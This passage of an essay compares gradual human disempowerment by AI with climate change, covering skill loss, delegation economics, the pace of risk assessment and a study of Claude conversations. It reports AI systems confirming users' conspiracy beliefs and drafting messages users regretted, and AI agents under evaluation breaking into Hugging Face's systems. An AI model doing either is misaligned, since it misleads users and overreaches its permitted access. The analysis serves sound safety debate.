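Patients could benefit overall even if the Polish drop in detection was real. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7% without. If AI raises the detection rate by 8 percentage points when it is on and lowers it by 6 when it is off, a clinic that used it in more than about 43% of procedures would find more adenomas overall. Budzyń and colleagues say such trials may exaggerate the gain, because using AI may already have made the doctors worse at working without it. If that accounted for 6 of the 8 points, the clinic would have to use AI in more than 75% of procedures to find more adenomas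 overall. Either way, a clinic that always had working AI would not find fewer adenomas. The lost skill would matter when the system failed or when the clinic wanted to stop using it.

### People who never learn the skill

*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes losing an existing skill as the most visible kind of harm and, in principle, the simplest to fix, since people can start practising again. Someone who never learned the skill has nothing to recover. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), the systems that now track AI use make it far easier to see how people apply the skills they have than whether they are forming new ones.

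Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested learning directly with nearly 1,000 high school students in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024). The experiment took place in about fifty classes in Turkey, over four 90-minute mathematics sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some students practised with an ordinary chat version of GPT-4, some with a version with instructions designed to protect learning, and the rest without AI.

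Students with the ordinary version scored 48% higher during practice. When they later worked alone, they scored 17% lower than students who had never had AI. The protective version raised practice grades by 127% and largely avoided the later loss. Of the results in these studies, this is the closest to replacing coal with wind, because changing the tool removed most of the harm and kept the immediate benefit.

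People may not choose the safer version, though. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports online experiments with 1,222 people. In one, some participants solved fraction problems with GPT-5 available in a sidebar, which then disappeared without warning. These participants got 71% of the last three problems right, compared with 77% for people who worked alone throughout.

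How people used the AI mattered more than whether they had it. Those who mostly asked it for answers got 65% right, while those who asked for hints or explanations got 76%. People were not randomly assigned to these groups, so those who wanted hints may have been more motivated, although the groups had similar scores at the start. Although everyone could get hints and nobody had a competitor to beat or pay at stake, 61% of the people with AI mostly asked for answers.

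Better technology may also have opposite effects in the two cases. Better solar panels make it easier to give up coal. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, a more capable AI system widens the range of starting points from which people end up with low skill, and it makes the apparent gains last longer before the loss shows.

### From lost skill to lost influence

People can lose a skill without losing influence. *Who's in Charge?* gives the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but can still go where they want because they have satellite navigation. On this account, losing a skill disempowers people only if they needed it to see their situation accurately, to judge what matters to them, or to act on that judgement.

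Several more things would have to happen before the dip in the Polish clinics became a loss of influence. The doctors would have to lose the ability to tell when the AI was wrong, and the hospital would have to run out of alternatives, such as a rival supplier or older colleagues who could retrain the staff. The system, or whoever controlled it, would then have to work against patients, perhaps by recommending expensive procedures they didn't need, and stay in place despite their complaints. Finally, the same thing would have to happen in so many institutions that courts and governments could no longer intervene. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* therefore does not count dependence, temporary delegation or a limited interruption of control as permanent disempowerment.

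People can also lose influence while keeping all their skills. Suppose a region needs 100 radiologists to read its mammograms. If 40 of them strike, 40% of the work goes undone and the region has to negotiate. But if AI cuts the work by 44%, as it did in Sweden, the region needs only 56 radiologists. The 60 still working can then read all the mammograms, and the strike fails. Training cannot separate the benefit from the harm here, because the same reduction in work that allows cheaper and faster screening also weakens the strike.

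This is a small-scale example of the mechanism behind the gradual disempowerment thesis, but the radiologists lost their influence to the people who run the hospitals, not to the AI. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes by a critic of the thesis, argues that if AI systems do what their owners want, the likely result is extreme concentration of power among a few people. The critic doesn't see how the heads of the leading states and AI companies would lose control too. After a couple of days of reading, the critic guesses that a world in which everyone loses influence to well-behaved AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals. This is little reassurance for most people, who could still lose their influence to a few hundred owners.

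### The price of holding back

A firm that refuses to delegate to AI may pay far more than one that gives up fossil fuels. Take a firm with costs of 100, of which 5 go on energy and 60 on staff. If clean energy is 20% more expensive, switching to it raises the firm's costs to 101. If AI can do half the staff's work at a tenth of the price, a rival that uses it cuts its costs to 73, leaving a firm that abstains with costs 37% higher. These figures are invented, but most firms spend much more on people than on energy.

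Steelmakers and other heavy energy users are an exception, and governments can protect them. The European Union, for example, charges importers for the carbon that foreign producers emit in making steel and cement. A similar charge on goods made with too little human control would require customs officers to measure that control.

Kulveit and colleagues describe further pressures. Employers pay social security contributions for people and must meet minimum wages and safety standards, but they face few equivalent costs for AI systems. Firms and workers may also stop investing in a skill because they expect AI to take it over. If young doctors avoid radiology for that reason, hospitals will be short of radiologists ten years later and will need AI to fill the gap, even if the technology is less capable than expected.

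Restraint should be easier with AI in one respect, because a country that keeps its officials capable and its citizens needed keeps much of the benefit at home, whereas the benefit of cutting emissions goes to the whole world. Voters could support that restraint out of self-interest. But the people who decide to delegate to AI often don't bear the loss. A manager who replaces forty employees with AI gets credit for the savings, while the employees lose their income and bargaining power. Those who do bear the loss may also approve of it, since users tend to rate disempowering conversations with AI more highly than average.

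### The aristocrats' decline

A group can lose power without becoming worse off. European aristocrats lost much of their influence as industry grew, yet many stayed rich, and they benefited from trains and new medicines along with everyone else. Most other people gained a great deal, so few now regret the change. People might likewise end up with a small share of a much larger economy. If the human share fell from 100% to 10% while the economy grew fiftyfold, people would have five times as much as before. They could trade peacefully with AI systems that had different goals, and if those systems had interests that matter morally, the systems' gains would count too.

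The sum works only if people can keep their 10%. Many aristocrats could live on land and investments because the law continued to protect their property. In Russia, where it didn't, the nobility lost its estates after 1917, and many nobles lost their lives. It is also unclear what people could offer in trade. If an AI system could do a day's work for $1 of electricity, nobody would pay a person much more than $1 for the same work, so people could still sell their labor but wouldn't earn enough to buy food.

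People would then have to live on property or public payments. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* gives three reasons for optimism about this: people own the capital now; AI systems may earn little more than they cost to run, because companies can always make more copies; and governments could tax any earnings above that cost at over 50% and give the money to people. These are good reasons to doubt that people as a group would quickly become poor, but most individuals own little capital, and a government can repeal a tax.

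The example of the aristocrats therefore shows that a smaller share isn't a catastrophe in itself, but it doesn't show that a smaller share is safe. Kulveit and colleagues would count the decline as an enormous loss even if people remained comfortable, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards its own ends. Someone who cares only about living standards would disagree, and facts about AI could not settle that dispute.

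### Is there a clean way to delegate?

Clean energy replaces the source of the harm and keeps the benefit. The closest equivalents for AI would be making delegation reversible, maintaining people's skills, and letting people veto AI systems' decisions.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists properties that make a task safer to hand over to AI. One is reversibility, or how far the effects can be undone. An office can discard a bad email draft, but it can't take back an email the AI has already sent. Another is how easily people can check the result. A simple program can verify every step of a formal mathematical proof, so a mathematician can reject a faulty proof without being able to write a better one. For tasks like these, people can get most of the benefit and still make the final decision.

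However, it is easier to undo something an AI has done than to stop relying on the AI. A tax office might be able to withdraw any letter its AI sends, but if it has dismissed the staff who used to write them, it can't take the work back. An office can become irreversibly dependent on AI this way after handing over thousands of tasks, even if each one can be undone. To keep its reliance reversible, the office would have to keep some trained staff, hold its own records in a usable form, and avoid software that works with only one supplier. All of this costs money, though less than refusing to use AI.

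Having people work without AI to maintain their skills can harm the public. If a hospital did 200 of every 1,000 colonoscopies without AI to keep its doctors in practice, and AI really raises the share of patients in whom doctors find adenomas by 8 percentage points, the hospital would miss adenomas in about 16 patients that it could have found with AI. In Norway, the experienced doctors did just as well without AI, so there might be no additional missed adenomas there. Doctors can also practise on stored images from patients whose diagnosis is already known, which takes staff time but puts nobody at risk.

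People tend to accept an AI system's suggestions, so a veto is less useful than it sounds. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of the 40 test cases, far more often than in real use, so the experiment shows that readers can be misled but doesn't measure how often this happens in practice. In a smaller study, ten British readers caught 71% of a set of cancers on their own, but only 39% of the same cancers when they used an AI system that had missed them.

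People can also veto good advice. In a trial with 50 doctors, also in Sánchez's review, GPT-4 scored 92% on written cases when it worked alone. Doctors who could consult it scored 76%, barely above the 74% of doctors who couldn't. As AI systems become more reliable than the people checking them, vetoing their advice often will make results worse, but a veto preserves no influence if people never use it.

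This problem is much smaller when the veto concerns goals instead of facts. A patient can refuse an operation without being better than an AI system at diagnosis, and a client can dismiss a lawyer without knowing any law. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people could gain effective control by handing decisions to more competent AI systems that share their aims. That could be true if people can verify the systems' aims and can still dismiss the systems. But it is a poor reason to give up the power to dismiss them, because that power is most valuable if people have misjudged the systems' aims.

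Reversible arrangements, practice and vetoes protect people against bad decisions and dependence, but they would not make the radiologists' strike effective, because hospitals would still need fewer radiologists. To replace the bargaining power that came from being needed, people would have to rely on something else, such as votes, legal rights or a share in the ownership of AI.

### Limiting something that people want

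Countries can sensibly aim for net zero emissions because hardly anyone wants carbon dioxide in the air for its own sake. Delegating tasks to AI has benefits, such as finding more cancers, so aiming for zero delegation would be foolish. The catastrophe therefore shouldn't be defined by the amount of delegation. Two countries might each hand 80% of their official decisions to AI. A country that keeps trained staff, can change suppliers and has courts that can order a system switched off may be far from the point of no return, while one without these safeguards may have passed it.

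A danger limit on total delegation would have the same fault. It would restrict the use of AI in mammography along with everything else, and might still permit a small but irreversible transfer, such as giving an AI system sole command of a country's police. A better limit would specify what people must remain able to take back.

Rivals' ability to cooperate also depends on whether the harm can be separated from the benefit. In the earlier example of ten states, restraint was in each state's interest only if the range of possible thresholds was no wider than 18.75 units. If a cleaner technology halved what each state gave up by holding back, that limit would rise to 50 units, so the states could cooperate while knowing much less about where the threshold was. If better AI doubled what each state gave up, the limit would fall to about 8.3 units.

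Rivals are therefore most likely to agree on safeguards that require little sacrifice, such as keeping suppliers replaceable and keeping staff practised at the work they delegate. They will find it hardest to agree where delegating to AI gives them the greatest advantage over one another, as it may in war.

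## Can scientific assessment keep up with AI?

Governments negotiating a climate limit start from a shared account of the science from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations set up in 1988. Its authors review published research and judge how strongly the evidence supports each conclusion, but the IPCC does no research of its own.

An assessment cycle is the time from one authoritative scientific review of a risk to the next. The IPCC's sixth cycle ran from 2015 to 2023. Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues write in *Potential futures for the IPCC's approach to artificial intelligence* that more than 700 authors and thousands of reviewers worked on it. The full assessment is about 8,000 pages long. The seventh cycle is due to end in 2029 or 2030.

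### Why the IPCC takes so long

*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) describes the procedure. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau chooses authors based on expertise, region, gender and discipline. The authors write drafts, which go through several rounds of outside review. They settle disagreements by discussion and never vote. They express remaining uncertainty in standard terms, such as "likely", which always means a probability of at least 66%.

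Governments then have to approve the summary for policymakers by consensus. This is slow, but it gives the reports much of their force, because governments that have approved a summary rarely dispute it in later climate negotiations. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, defended the pace in the interview *'We are not in crisis'* (Mivielle, 2025). He said the IPCC is not "a 24/7 news organisation" and would lose its authority if it compromised its procedures.

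Politics causes some of the delay. In 2028 governments will review their progress under the Paris Agreement, and they disagree about whether all three main IPCC reports should come out first. In October 2026, for the sixth meeting in a row, they failed to agree on a timetable, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia are among those that want the reports on climate impacts and on cutting emissions to appear after the review. Supporters of a slower timetable say developing countries need time to study the drafts and publish their own research.

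*Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists four remaining timetable options, under which the last of the three reports would appear between September 2028 and July 2029. *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (Carbon Brief, 2026) reports that on 4 December governments agreed a budget for 2027 but put off the timetable until a meeting in March. The physical science report from the sixth cycle covers research available by January 2021. Its successor will appear in April 2028 at the earliest, more than seven years after that cutoff.

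### Faster reports on AI

AI has two international assessments, both much quicker than those for climate. Governments at the 2023 AI summit in Bletchley, England, commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which first appeared in January 2025. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), came out a year later with contributions from over 100 experts.

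Even a year between reports proved too long, so the report's leaders published an early update in October 2025. They explained why in Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. Since the start of that year, the best score on a very hard test called Humanity's Last Exam had risen from about 5% to 25%. Models trained to reason step by step had gone from a novelty to daily use by millions of people. A second update followed in November.

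The other body is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026). Its 40 members first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July. A brief followed on 21 September about an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page, the next annual report will inform a UN meeting in May 2027.

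Both bodies save time by leaving out government approval. The UN does not review or approve its panel's findings, as the panel explained in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), and the experts behind the International AI Safety Report have full discretion over its content. However, this lets a government reject an inconvenient finding on the grounds that it never agreed to it. Bommasani, writing before the UN panel existed, considered the International AI Safety Report the best synthesis of evidence available for AI policy, but not a process for forming a consensus. Yoshua Bengio chairs that report and co-chairs the UN panel, so governments should not treat agreement between the two as independent confirmation. The panel's mandate excludes military AI, where rivals may find it hardest to hold back.

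Assessors who work quickly still need a method for estimating risk. The European Union's code of practice for advanced AI calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, find no consensus on what that is. Engineers can estimate the chance of a reactor accident by listing the ways the reactor could fail and combining their probabilities. Nobody can write such a list for an AI system that people use for almost everything. Jackson and colleagues concentrate on misuse and some ways of losing control of AI systems, and they leave out the displacement of workers. Assessors have even less guidance when the danger comes from the combined effect of many ordinary business decisions.

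### How much changes between reports

People are warming the world by about 0.27 °C per decade, according to *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2024* (Forster, Smith and colleagues, 2025). That is about 0.2 °C over an eight-year IPCC assessment cycle. The estimated range for Greenland's tipping point is 2.6 °C wide, so the world warms by about a twelfth of that range in one cycle. An old IPCC report is therefore still a fair guide to how close the danger is.

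AI abilities change much faster. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI systems choose experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments for eight open-ended problems in AI research and drew conclusions from the results, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Compared with the best attempt on each problem among 24 human experts, it used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently. This efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, and at that rate it would grow sixteenfold in a year.

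The UN panel cites a slower trend, in which the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. This is how much a quantity would grow between reports at the slowest and fastest of these rates:

| Interval | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| UN panel's July report to its September brief | 1.3 times | 1.9 times |
| UN panel's July report to May 2027 | 2.7 times | 10 times |
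| One year (International AI Safety Report) | 3.3 times | 16 times |
| Eight years (IPCC's sixth cycle) | 13,000 times | 4 billion times |

A trend like this would run into some limit long before eight years were up, so the last row is not a forecast. But a body that reported every eight years could not promptly tell governments that the trend had ended.

Reports are also out of date on the day they appear. If writers stop collecting evidence for an annual report three months before publication, that evidence is 15 months old by the time the next edition replaces it. A quantity that doubled every three months would by then be 32 times the reported figure.

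In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI (2026) estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Because a percentage can't keep doubling, it makes more sense to extrapolate the odds of success, which rose from 0.30 to 0.85, or by a factor of about 2.9. If the odds rose by the same factor again over the next seven months, the agents would complete about 71% of such tasks in May 2027, when the UN panel's next report is due. Success rates also varied widely by type of task. In October the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

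### Ability and adoption

None of these figures measures human influence. People lose influence only after institutions start using an AI system, so a system that is sixteen times as efficient at research does not reduce people's say over how they are governed by the same factor.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that new AI methods take a long time to come into wide use. They distinguish inventing a method from building products with it, and both from adoption by people and organisations. Adoption is slow because organisations have to change how they work, and it is especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign their buildings and production lines around electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American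 adults had used generative AI. Most used it rarely, so it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

The UN panel reports that over a billion people now use conversational AI every week, less than four years after ChatGPT appeared. The World Wide Web took about 15 years to bring the internet to a billion users. However, use is far lower in poorer countries, and the number of users is a weak measure of how much people delegate to AI, because someone who asks a chatbot for one recipe a week counts the same as an official who lets it decide every case.

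Institutions adopt AI at very different speeds. At OpenAI, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at list prices. In Sweden, the breast screening trial described in the previous section enrolled its first women in April 2021 and reported its final results in January 2026. Such caution gives assessors time, but it also means that the best evidence about AI in breast screening concerns software more than five years old.

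Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI's abilities should not be mistaken for its effects, but the history they rely on, the slow adoption of electric motors in factories, may be a poor guide to the next few years. AI systems can already write much of the software an office needs to use them, whereas electric motors could not redesign factories. Firms will also not wait forty years to adopt AI if their competitors have used it to cut costs.

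Even if governments adopt AI slowly, a slow assessment can report the change too late. Suppose AI makes 5% of a government's decisions without human review, and that share doubles every two years. It would reach 80% within one eight-year assessment cycle. Annual assessors would see 7% after the first year and 10% after the second, and would have several chances to warn of the trend before the share reached half. If human influence declines only as fast as AI is adopted, yearly reports may be frequent enough, provided that assessors measure adoption as carefully as AI test scores.

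### When the speed itself is dangerous

A system can also tip because the pressure on it rises too quickly, even if a slower rise to the same level would leave it stable. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2012) calls this rate-dependent tipping. Peat soil is a possible example. Microbes give off heat as they break down peat, and this heat escapes if the climate warms slowly. If the climate warms quickly, heat builds up in the soil and makes the microbes work faster, which can lead to runaway heating that researchers call a "compost bomb".

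A short equation has the same property:

dx/dt = (x + λ)² − μ

Here λ is the pressure, which rises at a steady rate r, and μ is a positive constant. At any fixed pressure, the system has a stable resting state at −λ − √μ and a ridge above it at −λ + √μ. As the pressure rises, both move downwards at speed r, and the system has to follow. Because the squared term is never negative, the system can't move downwards faster than μ. If r is greater than μ, the system falls behind until it is over the ridge.

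Suppose μ is 1 and the system starts at rest. If the pressure rises by 0.9 per unit of time, the system trails slightly behind its resting state but never crosses the ridge. If the pressure rises by 1.1, the system crosses after about 8 units of time and runs away. No particular level of pressure causes the crossing. If the pressure had stopped rising at any moment before the crossing, the system would have returned to rest.

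Societies adapt at a limited speed. Legislatures take years to write and amend laws, and training a medical specialist takes more than a decade. A country might manage a certain amount of delegation to AI if it arrived over thirty years, but lose control if the same amount arrived in three. In that case, there would be no threshold in AI ability to look for, and governments would have to limit the pace instead. Observers also could not count on slower recovery from shocks as a warning. Nobody has measured a critical rate for a society, so this is only a possibility, but it is a reason to slow down that doesn't depend on knowing where a tipping point lies.

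Oceans warm and ice sheets melt slowly, so much of the harm from greenhouse gas emissions arrives long after they are released. This delay leaves time to build sea walls, but it also means the world is already committed to changes that nobody can see yet. According to the IPCC's sixth assessment, the sea will rise by two to three metres over the next 2,000 years even if warming stops at 1.5 °C.

Slow institutions delay the effects of AI much as the ocean delays warming. The delay is useful because institutions that haven't adopted AI aren't yet committed to it. A ministry that still decides its own cases in 2030 can continue to do so, however good the software has become. It becomes committed when it dismisses its trained staff or stops replacing them, which takes months and may take a decade to reverse. However, institutional delay can end suddenly. The ocean can't release all its stored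 heat in one year, but a government could repeal a rule requiring human review, and a thousand offices could then switch on software that had been ready for years.

### Do expert panels understate risk?

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argue in *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (2013) that climate scientists tend to underestimate coming changes because their profession values restraint and they are wary of sounding alarmist. The IPCC's sea level projections are a well-known example. In 2007 it projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. It left out rapid changes in the flow of ice sheets, which scientists didn't yet understand well enough to model. The IPCC disclosed this omission, but newspapers and planners often repeated the range without the caveat. In 2013, after including some of these changes, the IPCC raised the top of its range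 to 82 centimetres.

The IPCC has also overstated risks. One of its 2007 reports said Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, a claim with no sound scientific basis, and the resulting embarrassment helped bring about an independent review of its procedures in 2010. This one error doesn't cancel the IPCC's general tendency to understate risks, but it explains why panels are so careful.

A panel on AI could be more likely than a climate panel to understate risk, at least the risk of disempowerment. Disempowerment has no past case, so authors who report only what the evidence establishes will have little to say about it. The UN panel describes an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers need evidence to act but may get it too late for action to help.

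On the other hand, no government can tone down the UN panel's findings, and the panel's public language is blunt. The press release for its September brief states that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". The brief itself rightly neither predicts a severe loss of control nor treats the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will remain controllable.

Panels could also publish the spread of their members' views. Suppose eight of ten experts put the chance of some disaster at 2% and the other two put it at 30%. If all ten have to agree on one sentence, they will probably call the risk low. But their average estimate is 7.6%, and a government might well want to know why the two dissenters' estimates are so much higher.

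### Letting AI do the reading

Although AI creates the problem, it may also speed up the assessors, who need the help. The IPCC's first assessment cited studies equal to about 60% of the climate literature of its time, and the sixth only about 15%, according to Al Khourdajie (2025) in *The role of artificial intelligence in climate change scientific assessments*. Stricter selection may explain some of the fall, but assessors could also be missing important findings. Buck and colleagues cite work in which AI agents complete systematic reviews in hours instead of the usual months, and the UN panel reports that AI may have cut the work of screening papers by roughly 60% in some settings.

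Screening is also easy to check. Suppose an AI system sorts 10,000 papers and rejects 9,000 as irrelevant. If people read 300 of the rejected papers, chosen at random, and find none that are relevant, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the rejected papers are relevant. Up to 90 relevant papers might still have been missed, but the reviewers know roughly how large that number could be and can read more papers to reduce it.

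Al Khourdajie wrote in 2025 that AI tools could not properly assess the quality of a study or weigh conflicting results. Models have improved greatly since then and now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. But computers can check proofs, and they have no similar way to check a judgement that one imperfect study deserves more trust than another.

When a panel uses AI to assess the climate, the concern is mainly accuracy, since the company that supplies the AI has little interest in where Greenland's tipping point lies. A panel that used commercial AI to assess AI would rely on the companies it was assessing. Those companies could change or withdraw the model during a review. The model's summaries might also slightly favour its maker, or AI in general, in ways that no single summary would reveal. Using models from several suppliers would help, as would running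 downloadable models on the panel's own computers. But models trained on similar data may share the same bias, so some experts would have to keep reviewing a sample of the evidence without AI. Without this practice, the panel could also lose its ability to judge the evidence independently.

Reading the literature is only part of what makes assessment slow. AI could not have settled the argument over the IPCC's timetable, which spanned six meetings. AI might even make agreement harder. Buck and colleagues imagine interest groups using it to produce "shadow versions" of the IPCC's reports from the same literature, so every reader could choose the version that suits them.

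### How early a warning has to come

Risks can be tracked between full assessments. Forster and colleagues update the main climate indicators every year, using the IPCC's methods, so people can learn how much the world has warmed without waiting until 2028. A similar project for AI could publish a few indicators every month. Even a quantity that doubled every three months would grow by only 26% between readings. Buck and colleagues argue that a constantly changing database would not give climate negotiators the stable, shared text they need. For AI, one body could decide every few years which indicators matter and how to measure them, while a small technical office publishes the readings without reopening those decisions each time.

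Up-to-date measurements are of little use if governments then spend years deciding what to do. Suppose that an indicator becomes dangerous at 100 and doubles every three months. Governments that need a year to respond have to start when it reaches about 6, when almost everyone will think they are overreacting. If they can respond within three months, they can wait until it reaches 50. If the indicator instead tracks AI adoption and doubles every two years, governments that need a year can wait until it reaches about 71. Warming is slower still, and governments that need twenty years to respond have to start about 0.5 °C below the limit they want to keep.

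One way to respond faster is to agree on the actions in advance and let an indicator trigger them. American bank law has worked like this since 1991. As a bank's capital falls through a series of levels, regulators must impose increasingly strict measures, without first having to argue that the bank is in trouble. Near the bottom, they normally have to close it within months. But the US Government Accountability Office concluded in 2011 that these rules had not prevented heavy losses to the deposit insurance fund during the financial crisis. Capital is a late indicator, and many banks were beyond saving by the time theirs had fallen far enough to trigger action.

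Unemployment would also be a late indicator for AI, because people may lose much of their bargaining power before they lose their jobs. A test of how long an office takes to do its work without AI would probably show a change earlier, although offices could prepare for it. The authority to act would also have to lie outside the companies concerned. Anthropic agreed in advance to pause if its safeguards fell behind, but it was able to withdraw that promise itself.

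Triggers that go off early will sometimes raise false alarms, so the first measures should be cheap and easy to reverse. For example, if an office's recovery time had lengthened for three readings in a row, the rule might require it to keep its remaining trained staff for another year. A false alarm would cost a year's wages, but if the alarm was real, the office would still have people who could take the work back while a slower panel interpreted the readings.

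## What if the people affected endorse the loss?

An office that has kept its trained staff can take its work back from AI, but it may choose not to, because the staff are glad to be rid of the work or the public prefers the AI's decisions. If whole societies felt this way, people could lose most of their influence while approving of every step.

If people approve of losing influence to AI, it is less clear that the loss is a catastrophe, and also less likely that anyone will raise the alarm. Smokers in 1950 enjoyed cigarettes and rarely complained about them, but their enjoyment didn't prevent lung cancer. Researchers found the danger by comparing the smoking habits of patients with and without the disease. By contrast, a woman who happily hands the family firm to her daughter loses influence over it without being harmed. Losing influence to AI falls somewhere between these cases, because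 people's approval may not make the loss harmless but is relevant to whether it counts as a harm.

### What 1.5 million conversations show

The best evidence about approval comes from *Who's in Charge?*, in which researchers at Anthropic, the ACS Research Group and the University of Toronto analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. To protect privacy, the team looked at each conversation in isolation, so they studied what they call situational disempowerment. By their definition, people are situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not true to their own values, or their actions do not fit those values.

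Someone might be deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI system might convince them that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into ranking economic needs above the environment when they would otherwise do the opposite, or draft a public comment for them that doesn't express what they think.

Transcripts rarely show what a person truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. A doctor has this potential over a patient because the doctor controls the treatment and much of what the patient knows about it, but a good doctor does no harm with it. Claude models rated the potential in each relevant conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. Over 95% of the ratings fell within one level of a human's rating, which is a loose standard on a scale with only four levels.

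Severe cases were rare, but AI companies handle so many conversations that small percentages add up:

| What the researchers looked for | Share of conversations | Number in 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% | 76,000 |
| Signs that beliefs had become distorted | 0.048% | 48,000 |
| Signs that actions had become distorted | 0.018% | 18,000 |
| Signs that value judgements had become distorted | None found | – |
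| A severely vulnerable user | About 0.3% | 300,000 |

Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer than severe potential to distort beliefs, but each still appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. The risk was highest in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8% of which had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion. The figure was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of use.

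The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average, whether the potential was for distorted beliefs, value judgements or actions. But these users chose to leave a rating, they rated the conversation as a whole, and they never saw a less disempowering answer for comparison. They may have liked the warm tone or the quick solution. The ratings show that the potential for disempowerment didn't put users off, but they don't show that users wanted it.

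Training AI systems on what users like could make the problem worse. The researchers tested this with a preference model, a program that scores answers during training, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to pick the best. The answers it picked were about as disempowering as the answers overall, so it neither pushed Claude towards disempowering people nor did much to prevent it.

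### Regret and continued belief

Some users sent partners, relatives or people they were dating messages that Claude had drafted, and regretted it. They told Claude "It wasn't me" or said they should have trusted their own intuition. Other users came to believe conspiracy theories that Claude had confirmed, such as that the police or intelligence agencies were watching them. Because of these beliefs, some ended relationships or prepared public announcements. The consequences included financial losses and legal trouble, yet most of these users kept believing the theories.

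The ratings show the same split. Conversations with signs of distorted actions scored well below average, while those with signs of distorted beliefs scored above it. A likely reason is that someone who sends a bad message soon learns that something went wrong, because a former partner, for example, answers angrily or not at all. But someone who believes that neighbours are spying on them can take every parked car as confirmation.

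An alarm based on complaints would therefore miss most of the false beliefs. It would catch regretted messages, but not all of them, because people who regret taking Claude's advice may never come back to say so. This is why the researchers regard their figures for actual harm as a lower bound.

None of these figures measures human influence over a society. Someone might see their situation accurately and act on their own values in every conversation, but live in a country where elections no longer change anything. People might also take bad romantic advice from AI while keeping full control of their country's courts. Single conversations also can't show whether a person grows more dependent over the years. In the rated sample, the share of conversations with disempowering potential rose during 2025, but the researchers couldn't tell whether this was because the models changed, the users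 changed, or different people started leaving ratings.

The researchers suggest how the personal and the social might connect. If people working with AI outcompete people working alone, but produce results that reflect their own values less well, important work could drift away from what people care about even while a person still signs off on all of it. This is plausible, but the conversations don't test it.

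### How unusual heat becomes normal

Climate change has a weaker form of the same problem. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, studied 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the mainland United States. They compared how often people in each county mentioned the weather with how far that week's temperature was from its 1980s average.

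People posted more about unusual temperatures, but only for a while. After a county had been unusually cold at the same time of year for about five years in a row, the cold no longer prompted extra posts, and interest in humid heat faded even faster. People seemed to judge what was normal by the weather of two to eight years earlier. The researchers also estimated people's mood from the wording of posts that didn't mention the weather. Mood still suffered after five to ten years, so people had stopped remarking on the temperatures without getting used to them.

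A standard that moves this quickly hides most of the change. At the current rate of 0.27 °C per decade, the world warms by about 0.14 °C in five years, a tenth of the 1.4 °C it has warmed since pre-industrial times. Moore and colleagues applied their results to simulations of the United States in this century under very high emissions, and found that 26% of years would seem cooler than normal when judged by recent experience.

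The study covers average temperatures, but floods or wildfires may stay memorable for longer. Posting about the weather is also different from supporting a climate policy. Still, the study shows that a large population can stop noticing a harmful change within a few years, long before a new generation grows up.

People endorsing the loss is a smaller problem for the climate than for AI, because temperature records preserve the old standard after people have forgotten it. Unlike heat, AI can also persuade people to like the change it causes, since AI systems talk to people, who increasingly learn from them what is normal, what is possible and what they ought to want.

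### Adjusting to what is left

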